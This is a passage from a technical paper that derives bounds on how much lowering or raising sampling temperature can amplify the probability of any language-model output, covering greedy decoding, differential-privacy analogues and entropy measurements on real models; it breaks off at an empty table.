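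For the max-divergence, the upper and lower bounds both have short proofs. The log-ratio of a pair of tokens is the sum of the two tokens' log-ratios, and neither can exceed its own maximum, which gives the upper bound. The lower bound comes from taking the first token with the largest log-ratio, followed by the second token with the largest log-ratio in the resulting context. The second token's log-ratio is at least the minimum, over all contexts, of the largest log-ratio in each context.

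The max-divergence is a maximum over all possible outputs, so an output that passes through a one-in-a-trillion context counts as much as any other.

### Upper and lower limits that grow with length

Write m(c) for the max-divergence D_∞(p_T‖p) of the next token in context c, and suppose m(c) is at most d in every context the model can meet. Applying the upper limit one token at a time gives, for outputs of n tokens,

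D_∞(P_T‖P) ≤ n · d

The single-token bounds give values for d. Under cooling, the total is at most n(1 − T) ln V. Under warming, it is at most n(1 − 1/T) R, where R is now the largest logit range across all contexts.

These totals quickly become enormous. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, the bound for cooling to T = 0.9 is 1.18 nats per token, so the largest possible probability ratio grows by a factor of 128,000 every ten tokens. At 1,000 tokens the bound is about 1,176 nats, a factor of 10^511. If an unwanted output has an estimated probability of one in a million, or 13.8 nats of surprisal, the bound is vacuous from the twelfth token at T = 0.9 and from the fourth at T = 0.7.

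These bounds cannot be tightened much without more information about the model. Consider an artificial model that uses the same distribution at every position, regardless of context. If that distribution is the one with a leading token and a long flat tail, which came within about 0.7 nats of the single-token cooling bound, each position contributes 2.93 nats at T = 0.7, compared with the 3.53 that the bound allows. The model's actual worst case over 1,000 tokens is therefore about 2,930 nats.

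For a lower limit, any single output will do, because the maximum is at least as large as the log-ratio of whichever output we pick. A natural choice for T below 1 is the path that takes the top token at every step, and for T above 1 the path that takes the least likely token. On these paths each token attains m(c) in the context where it occurs, so

D_∞(P_T‖P) ≥ Σ_t m(c_t)

with the sum running over the contexts on the path. If m(c) is at least some ℓ > 0 in all of them, the worst case lies between nℓ and nd, and its growth really is linear.

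The upper and lower limits coincide when the positions are independent and all have the same distribution. Van Erven and Harremoës prove that Rényi divergences of every order, including the max-divergence, add up exactly over independent positions. For 100 independent draws from the three-token example with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the worst case at T = 0.5 is 0.2657 nats per token and 26.6 nats in total, a factor of about 3 × 10^11. It occurs when the top token is repeated 100 times, an output whose probability rises from 6.5 × 10^−23 to 2.3 × 10^−11. At T = 0.9, the total is 4.1 nats, a factor of 61. At T = 2, it is 65.7 nats and occurs when the least likely token is repeated 100 times.

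### When the growth slows or stops

The worst case cannot fall as outputs get longer, because the first n tokens are a function of the first n + 1, and applying the same function to two distributions cannot increase any Rényi divergence between them. Van Erven and Harremoës also show that, as n increases, the divergence converges to the divergence between the two distributions over infinite sequences. This limit may be infinite, but it is finite if the largest values of m(c) at each position have a finite sum.

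Under cooling, this happens when continuations become nearly certain. A top token with probability 1 − δ can gain at most −ln(1 − δ), which is about δ when δ is small. If δ starts at 0.1 and halves at each step along the path of top tokens, the output gains at most 0.21 nats in total, whatever its length. If δ instead stays at 0.001, the gain grows linearly but very slowly, reaching at most about 1 nat over 1,000 tokens. The max-divergence as a whole levels off only if every other path behaves the same way, since a single path on which the model stays uncertain is enough to keep it growing.

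When the model is nearly certain of the next token, warming can amplify an output far more than cooling can, because the least likely token is extremely rare and gains the most from warming. Consider a two-token vocabulary where the rarer token has probability 0.001. Cooling to T = 0.5 amplifies no output of 1,000 independent tokens by more than about 1 nat. Warming to T = 2 amplifies the rarer token by 3.42 nats each time it appears, or 3,423 nats if it fills all 1,000 positions. Under warming, the worst-case total grows more slowly where the distribution is close to uniform, and it stops growing where a cutoff leaves only one token.

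An output can gain thousands of nats and still be absurdly unlikely. In the warming example, its probability rises from 10^−3000 to about 10^−1513. The single-token inequality p_T(i) ≤ p_i^(1/T), valid for T above 1, carries over to sequences when we multiply it across the tokens:

P_T(x) ≤ P(x)^(1/T)

This limit depends only on the output's base probability, so outputs with the same base probability have the same limit, whatever their length. It requires no knowledge of the logits, but it is much weaker for sets. A set of 10^12 outputs, each with base probability 10^−24, has a total base probability of 10^−12. At T = 2 the inequality limits each output's probability to 10^−12, and these limits add up to 1, which places no constraint on the set.

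### The exact worst case

Adding up maxima can overstate the worst case, because the token with the largest log-ratio at one step may lead to contexts where little more can be gained. To find the exact value, we have to look ahead. Let W(c) be the largest log-ratio that any continuation of the prefix c can still add. It is 0 once the output is complete, and before that

W(c) = max_v [ ln (p_T(v | c) / p(v | c)) + W(c, v) ]

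where (c, v) is the prefix with token v appended. Every continuation begins with some token v, and the best continuation after v adds W(c, v), so the maximum over v covers all of them. Working backwards from complete outputs to the prompt gives W(prompt) = D_∞(P_T‖P).

A small model shows how much looking ahead can matter. Its first token is A with probability 0.6 or B with probability 0.4. After A, every later token is certain. After B, each later token follows the three-token example. For outputs of three tokens at T = 0.5, the log-ratios are:

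| Output | First token | Next two tokens | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and its certain continuation | +0.1431 | 0 | 0.1431 |
| B and then the top token twice | −0.2624 | +0.5314 | 0.2690 |
| Worst case at each position, added up | +0.1431 | +0.5314 | 0.6745 |

The true worst case is 0.269 nats, on the path through B. The greedy path, which takes the top token at every step, goes through A and reaches 0.143 nats. Adding the worst case at each position gives 0.675 nats, which no output can reach because it combines the gain from choosing A with gains that exist only after B.

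The most amplified output is also not the most probable one. Cooling raises the probability of the path through B from 0.144 to 0.188, a larger proportional increase than that of the output through A, which rises from 0.6 to 0.692. If the sampler tempered whole sequences instead, A would have the largest log-ratio, at 0.421 nats. The KL chain rule gives a much smaller total of 0.074 nats. The first token contributes 0.018, and the two later tokens together contribute 0.182 after B, weighted by B's tempered probability of 0.308.

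For longer outputs, both the lower limit from the greedy path and the upper limit from summing the maxima can be far from the true worst case. With two tokens, the path through A is still the worst case. From three tokens on, the path through B overtakes it and gains 0.266 nats with each further token, while the greedy path stays at 0.143 nats. At 101 tokens, the true worst case is 26.3 nats. The sum of the maxima is close, at 26.7 nats, but the greedy path underestimates the probability ratio by a factor of more than 10^11. The upper limit is much looser if a model generates 100 independent blocks, each a copy of the three-token version. The worst cases of the blocks add, so the true worst case for the 300 tokens is 26.9 nats, compared with 14.3 on the greedy path and 67.5 from summing the maxima.

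At T = 2, the sum of the per-position maxima for the same model equals the true maximum for the whole sequence. Raising the temperature makes B more likely, and B leads to the contexts where later tokens can gain the most log-probability. The maxima at the three positions therefore all occur along one sequence, and they add up to 1.43 nats.

For a real model, the backward recursion is intractable because it has to visit every prefix. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, the exact worst case for three-token outputs requires the next-token distribution in 1 + 128,000 + 128,000² contexts, or about 16 billion model evaluations. A fourth token raises the number to about 2 × 10^15. Such recursions are practical when many histories lead to the same state, because the computation can then handle that state once. A language model's next-token distribution can depend on everything in its context, so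 different prefixes generally count as different states.

If the distribution depended only on the last k tokens, there would be at most V^k full-length states. The long-run growth per token would then equal the largest average log-ratio around any loop of states that the model can reach. The path after B is a loop of this kind, with an average of 0.266 nats.

When T < 1, a search can discard a branch if adding (1 − T) ln V nats for each remaining token would not raise it above the best output found so far. This allowance is so large that the search would discard few branches early on.

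### Outputs that end at different points

Outputs vary in length, but the end marker is a token like any other, with its own logit and log-ratio. We can treat every output as having the maximum length n by filling the positions after the marker with a padding symbol that has probability 1 at both temperatures. Padding adds nothing to the log-ratio, so the fixed-length results hold for outputs of up to n tokens, including the marker. The same bound applies to outputs that the sampler cuts off at n tokens, which have no marker.

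Without a length limit, the worst case can be infinite even when long outputs are rare. Suppose that at each step a model either continues with probability 0.6 or stops with probability 0.4. Cooling to T = 0.5 raises the probability of continuing to 0.692, and the average length, including the end marker, rises only from 2.5 to 3.25 tokens. An output that continues k times before stopping has a log-ratio of 0.143k − 0.262, which grows without bound as k increases. With a limit of 1,000 tokens, the worst case is 143 nats, for the output that continues at every step.

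If the two probabilities are swapped, so that stopping has probability 0.6, cooling most amplifies the output that stops at once, and the worst case is 0.143 nats for any length limit. Warming to T = 2 instead raises the log-probability of continuing by 0.117 nats per step, so the worst case again grows linearly with the length limit.

For a set S of outputs, it can pay to treat different lengths separately. An output of k tokens has a log-ratio of at most k·d, so if S_k is the part of S with length k,

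P_T(S) ≤ Σ_k exp(k · d) · P(S_k)

Suppose d is 0.2 nats, and an unwanted behaviour has base probability 10^−9 in answers of up to 20 tokens and 10^−15 in answers of 21 to 100 tokens. Using a length of 100 tokens for all answers gives a limit of 0.49. Using 20 tokens for the short answers and 100 for the long ones gives 5.4 × 10^−7. The smaller limit requires a separate estimate for the long answers, but a probability of 10^−15 is far too small to measure by counting samples.

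The bound depends on the number of tokens the model generates, including any that the user never sees. If a model writes 2,000 tokens of hidden reasoning and then a one-word answer, the answer is a function of the whole text. The max-divergence for the answer is therefore at most that for the whole text, by the post-processing rule in *Concentrated Differential Privacy*, but it can be just as large. For example, a program could read the 100 independent draws from the three-token example and print "yes" only if all of them are the top token. At T = 0.5, the probability of "yes" rises by the full factor of 3 × 10^11.

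### The parallel in differential privacy

The same linear growth appears in privacy research that uses language models to disguise who wrote a text. *ER-AE* (Bo, Fung and colleagues, 2019) gives a guarantee for texts of at most l tokens, with a total budget of (ε + ln s) · l, where s is the number of candidate tokens. Its method splits the vocabulary into tokens that are likely under the model and all the others, chooses between the two sets with a randomised rule, and then picks a token uniformly from the chosen set. With 20,000 candidates, the ln s term alone adds 9.9 nats per token.

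Mattern, Weggenmann and Kerschbaum (2022), in *The Limits of Word Level Differential Privacy*, observed that ordinary temperature sampling already has the form of a standard privacy method, the exponential mechanism. For an input x, this mechanism selects output y with probability proportional to

exp( ε · q(x, y) / (2Δ) )

where q(x, y) is a score for how well y suits x, and Δ is the most that the score of any y can change when the input changes. If the scores are the logits, this is a softmax with temperature T = 2Δ/ε, so each token costs ε = 2Δ/T and a paraphrase of n tokens costs ε · n. Mattern and colleagues keep Δ at or below 1 by constraining the logits to lie between 0 and 1. At T = 1, a paraphrase of 100 tokens then has a budget of up to 200 nats, which permits a factor of about 10^87 between the probabilities that two source texts give to the same paraphrase.

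The budget adds up over tokens for the same reason as the temperature bound. Each new token depends on the source text and the tokens already written. For any such prefix, the next token's probabilities under the two source texts differ by at most a factor of exp(ε), so the probabilities of a full n-token sequence differ by at most a factor of exp(nε). *DP-GTR* extends this count to several outputs, so a group of m paraphrases with n tokens each uses a budget of mnε. Similarly, in the temperature comparison, the max-divergence for k independent outputs taken together is k times the max-divergence for one.

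A privacy guarantee compares the output distributions for two inputs at one temperature, whereas the quantity here compares the distributions for one input at two temperatures. With logits in an interval of width 10, the privacy budget per token is 40 nats at T = 0.5, 20 at T = 1 and 10 at T = 2. The bound on the effect of changing the temperature from 1 to T, |1/T − 1| times the width, is 10, 0 and 5 nats at the same temperatures. Raising the temperature always improves the privacy guarantee, because it makes the outputs for different texts more alike, but above T = 1 it also moves the model further from its distribution at T = 1. A privacy guarantee must also hold in both directions, since either text could be the real one, while a safety estimate may only need the direction in which the probability rises.

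Mattern and colleagues point out that privacy methods which replace a text word by word output as many words as they receive. The set of all five-word outputs therefore has probability 1 for a five-word input and 0 for a six-word input, so no finite ε bounds the ratio. Changing the temperature cannot produce a zero probability, because a softmax gives every token, including the end marker, a positive probability at every T.

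They also criticise a way of stating the budget that makes it look small. Under metric privacy, the permitted log-ratio between two texts is ε times a distance between them, and the usual distances add up differences word by word. Moving "today" from the start of a sentence to its end therefore counts for more in a long sentence than in a short one, although it reveals about as much of the author's style. The total still grows with length, but the growth is in the distance, not in the reported ε. Quoting a temperature bound per token has a similar effect, because a figure of 0.27 nats looks small but has to be multiplied by the length of the output.

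A large worst-case budget can accompany a small measured effect. Mattern and colleagues paraphrased film reviews by ten authors with a fine-tuned GPT-2, then trained a classifier on the paraphrases to identify the authors. They measured its success with a correlation score, where 1 is perfect prediction and 0 is guessing. The score was 0.98 on the original reviews, 0.62 on paraphrases generated with 1/T = 0.05, and 0.66 on those generated with 1/T = 10. A 200-fold increase in the nominal budget therefore raised this attack's score by only 0.04.

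These results are hard to reconcile with the guarantee. If the logits lie between 0 and 1, then at T = 1 no token can be more than e times as likely as another, and with GPT-2's vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, the top token has a probability of at most about 0.005%. Sampling would then give nearly random tokens. But the reported paraphrases had a perplexity of about 34 at that temperature, lower than the 44.5 of the original reviews, which suggests fluent text. Some further restriction on the candidate tokens may explain this. If that restriction depended on the source text, it would break the guarantee, because a token could be available for one text and unavailable for another, making the ratio of its two probabilities infinite.

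Dwork, Rothblum and Vadhan proved in 2010 that the total bound grows more slowly if the guarantee is allowed to fail with a small probability. *Tight Bounds for Answering Adaptively Chosen Concentrated Queries* (2025) restates a result used in their proof, that two distributions with a max-divergence of at most ε in both directions have a KL divergence of at most ε(e^ε − 1). For ε = 0.1, this limit is about 0.011 nats, roughly a tenth of the worst case.

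The two comparisons also differ at low temperature. The privacy budget of 2Δ/T per token grows without limit as T approaches 0, because two source texts may have different top tokens, and the sampled token would then almost always show which text was used. With a single input, the top token is the same at both temperatures, and the amplification per token stays below ln V however low the temperature.

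## Greedy decoding as the zero-temperature limit

Greedy decoding always chooses the most probable token. Software usually offers it as the setting T = 0, although the softmax formula is undefined there because it divides every logit by T. To compare greedy decoding with the base distribution, we have to take the limits of the probabilities and divergences as T approaches 0.

### One token

Write p_top for the probability of the top token and divide the numerator and the denominator of the tempered distribution by p_top^(1/T):

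p_T(v) = (p(v) / p_top)^(1/T) / Σ_u (p(u) / p_top)^(1/T)

The ratio p(v) / p_top is 1 for a top token and less than 1 for every less likely token. As T falls to 0, the exponent 1/T grows without limit, so every ratio below 1 goes to 0 when raised to that power. With a single top token, the sum of these powers tends to 1 and p_T becomes a point mass on that token. If k tokens tie for the top, the sum tends to k and the probability of each tends to 1/k. In the three-token example with base probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the top token has probability 0.783 at T = 0.5, 0.970 at T = 0.2 and 0.999 at T = 0.1.

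*Formal Aspects of Language Modeling* (2023) gives the limit as a point mass on the largest entry, choosing the lowest index if several are tied. This describes greedy decoding but not the limit of the softmax, where tied tokens remain equally likely because equal logits give equal probabilities at every positive T. Deterministic greedy decoding therefore needs a separate tie-breaking rule, as *Composable Decoding on the Probability Simplex* (2026) points out.

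Ties occur in practice. In *Vega-Fafnir*, Khan and R (2026) ran greedy decoding on Qwen3-0.6B, a small model from Alibaba, in the 16-bit format BF16. The two largest logits were exactly equal at 1.5% of 18,689 positions, or about two ties in an answer of 125 tokens. BF16 keeps only eight significant bits, so the values it can represent between 16 and 32 are 0.125 apart, and nearby logits round to the same number.

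The max-divergence rises steadily on the way to the limit. The logit of the top token is never below the average logit, so each reduction in T raises the token's probability or leaves it unchanged. With a single top token,

D_∞(p_T‖p) = ln p_T(top) − ln p_top → −ln p_top

and the limit is the min-entropy H_∞(p). In the three-token example, the max-divergence is 0.266 nats at T = 0.5, 0.480 at T = 0.2 and 0.510 at T = 0.1, with a limit of 0.511. If k tokens tie, the limit is lower by ln k, but greedy decoding with a tie-breaking rule still reaches −ln p_top, because it gives one of the tied tokens all the probability. The two differ most for a uniform distribution, which cooling leaves unchanged, while tie-broken greedy decoding multiplies one token's probability by V.

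In the other direction there is no finite limit. By the sum identity,

D_∞(p‖p_T) = (1/T − 1) · R − D_∞(p_T‖p)

The first term grows in proportion to 1/T and the second never exceeds the min-entropy, so the difference goes to infinity as T approaches 0 unless all tokens are equally likely. In the example it is 1.5 nats at T = 0.5, 6.7 at T = 0.2 and 15.6 at T = 0.1. At T = 0 the middle token, with a base probability of 30%, never appears. As with a top-p cutoff, a token's frequency in greedy runs therefore gives no multiplicative bound on how often it can appear at T = 1.

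### The greedy sequence

Suppose there are no ties along the way. Greedy decoding then produces one fixed output for each prompt, the greedy sequence g, and the zero-temperature distribution P_0 gives it probability 1. Its log-ratio is −ln P(g). Every other output has probability 0 under P_0, so it cannot be the maximum and has no weight in the average. Hence

D(P_0‖P) = D_∞(P_0‖P) = −ln P(g) = Σ_t H_∞(c_t)

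where the sum runs over the contexts on the greedy path. The KL divergence and the max-divergence coincide, and so do the Rényi divergences of every order between them, since these never decrease as the order rises.

For 100 independent draws from the three-token example, the greedy sequence has a base probability of 6.5 × 10^−23. Greedy decoding raises this probability to 1, which is an increase by a factor of about 10^22, or 51 nats. Less confident predictions give larger factors. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) includes an example in which the most probable next word has probability 0.45. If this were true at all 100 steps, the greedy sequence would have a base probability of 2 × 10^−35.

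These factors apply to one exact string, which may be quite ordinary, since nearly every long output has a tiny probability. For a set S of outputs, P_0(S) is 1 if g belongs to S and 0 otherwise, so the amplification is 1/P(S) when g belongs to S. If S is the set of all polite answers, with base probability 0.9, and g is polite, greedy decoding raises the probability of S by a factor of 1.11, even if the probability of g itself rises by a factor of 10^22. The full factor applies to a set only if g accounts for almost all of the set's base probability.

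The greedy sequence also need not be the most probable one. *Large Language Models* (2026) notes that picking the likeliest token at each step can miss a better sequence that includes a less likely token. In Mattei and Loureiro's two-token counterexample, the greedy sequence has base probability 0.51 × 0.51 = 0.26, but the likeliest sequence starts with the other token and has probability 0.49 × 0.99 = 0.485. Greedy decoding amplifies the probability of its output by a factor of 3.84 and never produces the likeliest sequence, which appears in almost half of all samples at T = 1. Tempering whole sequences instead would produce the likeliest sequence in the limit, with an amplification of only 2.06. In general, the surprisal of the greedy sequence is at least the min-entropy of P taken over whole sequences.

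### How cold is cold enough

A model running at T = 0.05 is not quite greedy. How close it comes depends on the gaps between the top two logits. Write γ_t for the gap at step t of the greedy path. In that context, each of the other V − 1 tokens has a tempered probability of at most exp(−γ_t / T) times that of the top token, so the sampler picks one of them with probability at most (V − 1) · exp(−γ_t / T). Any output other than g must leave the greedy path at some first step, and until then its contexts are those of the greedy path. Only the gaps on that path matter. Adding the chances over n steps, with γ for the smallest gap, gives

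1 − P_T(g) ≤ n · (V − 1) · exp(−γ / T)

To keep this below a tolerance ε, it is enough that

T ≤ γ / ln(n · (V − 1) / ε)

For γ = 1, V = 128,000, n = 1,000 and a tolerance of 1%, the logarithm is 23.3, so T must be at most about 0.043. Length has little effect because it enters through a logarithm, and even for a million tokens the limit is about 0.033. The gap γ has a much larger effect, since halving it halves the maximum temperature.

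The factor V − 1 allows for the possibility that all the other tokens tie for second place. If we know p_top, we can do better. For T below 1,

(p(v) / p_top)^(1/T) ≤ (p(v) / p_top) · exp(−γ · (1/T − 1))

and summing over all tokens except the top one shows that the odds against the top token fall from (1 − p_top) / p_top by at least the factor exp(−γ · (1/T − 1)). With a gap of 1 and a top token at 60% in every step, T = 0.083 is then cold enough for the same 1,000 tokens and the same tolerance.

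However, assuming a gap of 1 at every step is optimistic. On 150 arithmetic and multiple-choice questions, Khan and R found a median gap of 3.12 along the greedy text of Qwen3-0.6B, but the gap was 0.25 or less at 8.1% of positions. The smallest nonzero gap was 0.125. With one close competitor at that gap, a sampler at T = 0.043 picks the runner-up about 5% of the time, and T must be 0.027 or lower to bring this below 1%. At an exact tie, the chance is one half at any temperature. Rounding can also change which token ranks first when two are nearly tied.

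Sampling at a low temperature can be almost indistinguishable from greedy decoding at most positions and still produce a different token at a few of them. The rest of the sequence then depends on which continuations are likely after that token.

### Letting the length grow first

For a fixed length n there are finitely many outputs. As T goes to 0, the log-ratio of the greedy sequence tends to −ln P(g) and every other log-ratio goes to minus infinity. The worst case therefore converges to the greedy surprisal:

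D_∞(P_T‖P) → −ln P(g) as T → 0, with n fixed

But the temperature at which it gets close depends on n, and the earlier A/B example shows how strongly. The greedy path in that example goes through A, after which every token has probability 1, so its surprisal is −ln 0.6 ≈ 0.51 nats at every length.

Now hold the temperature at T = 0.1 and let the output get longer. The first token is B with probability 0.017 instead of 0.4, a loss of 3.16 nats for any path that starts there. After B, each top token gains 0.510 nats, as in the three-token example. From nine tokens on, the path through B has a larger log-ratio than the greedy path, and at 1,000 tokens it stands at −3.16 + 999 × 0.510, or about 506 nats. The table gives the results for 1,000 tokens at several temperatures:

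| T | Chance of leaving the greedy path | Log-ratio of the greedy sequence (nats) | Worst case over all outputs (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.31 | 0.14 | 265 |
| 0.1 | 0.017 | 0.49 | 506 |
| 0.01 | 2.5 × 10^−18 | 0.51 | 471 |
| 0.001 | about 10^−176 | 0.51 | 106 |
| 0.0005 | about 10^−352 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| Limit at 0 | 0 | 0.51 | 0.51 |

The worst-case log-probability ratio peaks near T = 0.09. The greedy sequence becomes the most amplified output only below about T = 0.0008, although it already accounts for 98% of samples at T = 0.1.

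The worst case per token depends on the order of the two limits. If T goes to 0 first, it is 0.51/n, which tends to 0 as n grows. If n goes to infinity first, it is 0.510 nats at T = 0.1 and tends to 0.511 as T then goes to 0. The order matters because starting with B carries a single penalty of roughly 0.405/T nats, while the gain after B increases with every token, so a long enough output offsets the penalty, however large it is.

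At T = 0.01 and below, the amplified output is too rare for anyone to see, but at T = 0.1 it is not. The output that starts with B and then repeats the top token 999 times has a base probability of about 10^−222, but at T = 0.1 its probability is about 0.6%, or roughly one in 155 runs. It never occurs at T = 0. Someone who tested this model only at T = 1 and with greedy decoding would not see it, and would be wrong to assume that those tests cover the temperatures in between.

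In any single context, greedy decoding is the extreme case among lowered temperatures, because D_∞(p_T‖p) never exceeds −ln p_top for T below 1. Adding this up over a sequence gives, for every T from 0 to 1,

D_∞(P_T‖P) ≤ max over paths of Σ_t H_∞(c_t)

The greedy surprisal is the same sum taken along only the greedy path. It equals the maximum when all contexts have the same distribution, as in the 100 independent draws, and is far below the maximum when the greedy path leads into unusually predictable text.

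### How fast the surprisal grows on real models

The greedy surprisal is a sum of min-entropies. Researchers seldom report min-entropies, but they do report entropies, which are upper bounds on the min-entropies at each position. Entropy is the average surprisal of a token and min-entropy is the smallest, so H_∞(p) ≤ H(p).

Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, measured the branching factor, which they define as the exponential of the average entropy per token. A branching factor of 3 means the model is as uncertain as if it chose among three equally likely tokens at each step. They drew 50 samples per prompt from Llama-2 and Llama-3 models, at T = 1 with a top-p cutoff of 0.9, on tasks that included exam questions, news and stories. They compared pretrained models with aligned versions, which were trained further to follow instructions and suit human preferences.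 Alignment reduced the branching factor by a factor of two to five overall. The largest reductions were at the start of the output, where it fell from about 12 to 1.2 in some cases.

Branching factors of 12 and 1.2 correspond to 2.48 and 0.18 nats per token. Because the cutoff removes up to 10% of the probability, it can raise the top token's share by a factor of up to 1/0.9, so the min-entropy of the full distribution can exceed the measured entropy by up to 0.105 nats. The upper limits are therefore about 2.6 and 0.29 nats per token. Yang and colleagues also report branching factors between 1.23 and 1.35 for six models on science and mathematics questions, but these were measured at T = 0.6, so they apply to a move from T = 0.6 to greedy decoding and understate the effect of a move from T = 1.

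The average doesn't show how unevenly entropy is spread across tokens. In *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) collected more than a million tokens of reasoning from Qwen3-8B at T = 1 on problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME). About half of the tokens (50.64%) had an entropy below 0.01 nats, and only 20% had an entropy above 0.672 nats. At high-entropy positions, the model tended to write words such as "wait", "however" or "suppose", which turn the reasoning in a new direction. The low-entropy tokens were mostly word endings, pieces of code and parts of formulas.

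These thresholds set upper bounds on min-entropy. An entropy of 0.672 nats is almost exactly that of a 60/40 choice between two tokens. Any distribution with less entropy has a top token above 60%, so its min-entropy is at most 0.51 nats. An entropy below 0.01 nats puts the top token above 99.8% and limits the min-entropy to about 0.0013 nats. Together, the four-fifths of tokens with the lowest entropy can add at most 0.15 nats to the per-token average. The thresholds don't bound the min-entropy of the remaining fifth, where greedy decoding can gain most.

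Papamichalis and Ruane (2026), in *What Does Chain-of-Thought Entropy Measure?*, report the mean entropy per token of small models writing out their own solutions to school arithmetic problems. It was 0.09 nats for Qwen2.5-1.5B, 0.26 for its instruction-tuned version and 0.56 for a version trained to imitate the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. The instruction-tuned Qwen model was less certain than the base model, the reverse of the pattern in the Llama models. The vocabulary bound at T = 0, ln V or about 12 nats per token, is between 20 and 130 times these averages.

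None of these averages was measured along the greedy path, and mean entropy depends heavily on the text. When Papamichalis and Ruane fed Qwen2.5-1.5B reference solutions instead of its own, the mean entropy was 0.49 nats, more than five times as high. An average over sampled text can also overestimate or underestimate how fast greedy surprisal grows. In the A/B example, 40% of samples go through B, so long sampled outputs have an average entropy of 0.36 nats per token, while the greedy surprisal doesn't grow at all. If instead A has probability 0.51 and leads to an endless series of 51/49 choices, while everything after B is certain, the average over samples is 0.35 nats per token, but the greedy surprisal grows by 0.67 nats per token.

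The average surprisal of a sampled output converges to the average entropy along its own path as the output gets longer. Yang and colleagues use this result, and *Rethinking Probability-Based Reinforcement Learning From Posterior Concentration* (2026) draws on it to argue that long outputs of equal length have similar likelihoods. The convergence holds with probability tending to 1 for outputs drawn from the model. The greedy sequence is a single output and can be an exception, as in the three-token example, where sampled text has a surprisal of about 0.90 nats per token, against 0.51 for greedy text.

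Measurements on greedy text are scarcer. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2019) reports that greedy text from GPT-2 Large had a perplexity of 1.50 under the same model. The natural log of perplexity is the average surprisal per token, which is the growth rate we want, and here it is 0.41 nats. Human text had a perplexity of 12.38, or 2.5 nats per token, and text sampled from the model without a cutoff had a higher perplexity than human text. For this older model, an estimate from sampled text would have been at least six times too high.

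The logit gaps reported by Khan and R give a lower limit on greedy surprisal for a newer model. At a gap of γ_t, the runner-up has exp(−γ_t) times the top token's probability, so the top token's probability is at most 1 / (1 + exp(−γ_t)) and the min-entropy is at least ln(1 + exp(−γ_t)). This bound is 0.58 nats at a gap of 0.25 and 0.043 nats at the median gap of 3.12. The average is at least 0.065 nats per token if we assign 0.58 nats to the 8.1% of positions with gaps of at most 0.25, 0.043 nats to the rest of the lower half, and zero to the upper half. An average answer of 125 tokens then has a greedy surprisal of at least 8 nats, which is a probability ratio of about 3,000.

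The last column of the next table shows the amplification of the greedy sequence if each rate held for 100 tokens of greedy text:

| Model | Source | What the figure is | Nats per token | Factor over 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | Khan and R | Lower limit, greedy text | 0.065 | 650 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Papamichalis and Ruane | Mean entropy, own reasoning | 0.09 | 8,000 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | Papamichalis and Ruane | Mean entropy, own reasoning | 0.26 | 2 × 10^11 |
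| GPT-2 Large | *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* | Surprisal, greedy text | 0.41 | 4 × 10^17 |
| R1-Distill-1.5B | Papamichalis and Ruane | Mean entropy, own reasoning | 0.56 | 2 × 10^24 |

Extending these rates to thousands of tokens is risky, because they tend to fall as the text gets longer. In most of the cases Yang and colleagues examined, the branching factor declined over the output, even when the prompt was a string of random characters. Replacing the model's earlier text with random tokens raised the branching factor, but it then fell again. *On the Step Length Confounding in LLM Reasoning Data Selection* (2026) likewise finds that a model assigns higher log-probabilities to tokens near the end of a response than to those near the start.

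Greedy decoding also becomes predictable because it often gets stuck repeating itself. In the GPT-2 measurements, 73.66% of greedy outputs were repetitive, against 0.28% of human texts. *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (Pipis, Garg and colleagues, 2025) tested open reasoning models on AIME problems and counted a response as looping if some run of 30 tokens occurred at least 20 times. With greedy decoding, OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 30% of its responses, and QwQ-32B, the larger model it learned from, looped in 4%. Raising the temperature removed most of the loops.

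Whether the surprisal stops growing inside a loop depends on how high the probability of the next repetition becomes. Pipis and colleagues analyse a path-finding task in which an idealised model at a junction returns to the start with probability 0.3 and takes each of five branches with probability 0.14. From the start, it goes back to the junction with probability 0.7. Greedy decoding therefore circles between the two places forever. If the probabilities stay fixed, each round adds −ln(0.7 × 0.3) = 1.56 nats, and after 50 rounds the output has a base probability of about 10^−34. Transformers trained on a version of this task kept a roughly constant probability of returning. When one training example in a thousand was itself a loop, however, that probability climbed towards 1 as the loop went on, so the surprisal would level off. The real reasoning models behaved more like the second case,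 with the probability of repeating rising as the loop continued.

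## The worst case against what is typically sampled

Text sampled from the tempered model usually has a far smaller log-ratio than the worst case. For 1,000 independent tokens from the three-token example (base probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1) at T = 0.9, the worst case is 41 nats. It occurs when the output repeats the top token 1,000 times, which has a probability of only about 10^−204 even after tempering.

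A typical sample contains about 625 copies of the top token, 289 of the middle one and 85 of the rarest. Cooling raises the log-probability of each top token by 0.041 nats and lowers that of each middle token by 0.036 and each rarest token by 0.158. The gains add up to 25.7 nats and the losses to 23.9, which leaves a log-ratio of 1.8 nats, whereas the worst case has no losses to offset the gains.

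### First-order and second-order growth

The average log-ratio under the tempered distribution is the KL divergence D(p_T‖p). To see how it depends on temperature, write s = 1/T and define

A(s) = ln Σ_i p_i^s

The log-ratio of token i is then (s − 1) ln p_i − A(s). The first derivative A′(s) is the average of ln p_i under the distribution proportional to p^s, and the second derivative A″(s) is its variance under the same distribution. Averaging the log-ratio gives

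D(p_T‖p) = (s − 1) · A′(s) − A(s)

When we differentiate this with respect to s, the two A′ terms cancel and (s − 1) · A″(s) remains. The divergence is 0 at s = 1, so integrating from there gives an exact formula:

D(p_T‖p) = ∫ (s − 1) · Var_s(ln p) ds, from s = 1 to s = 1/T

where Var_s is the variance under the distribution proportional to p^s. For T near 1, the variance barely changes over the range of integration, and the formula reduces to

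D(p_T‖p) ≈ (1/T − 1)²/2 · Var(ln p)

The max-divergence behaves differently. Near s = 1, A(s) is about −(s − 1) · H, where H is the entropy of p. For T just below 1, the top token's log-ratio is therefore

D_∞(p_T‖p) ≈ (1/T − 1) · (H − H_∞)

where H_∞ is the min-entropy. For T just above 1, it is about (1 − 1/T) times the amount by which the rarest token's surprisal exceeds H. The max-divergence is thus first order in the temperature change and the KL divergence is second order. If the change is ten times smaller, the worst case per token shrinks by a factor of about ten and the average by a factor of about a hundred, as the three-token example shows:

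| T | Max-divergence (nats per token) | KL divergence (nats per token) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
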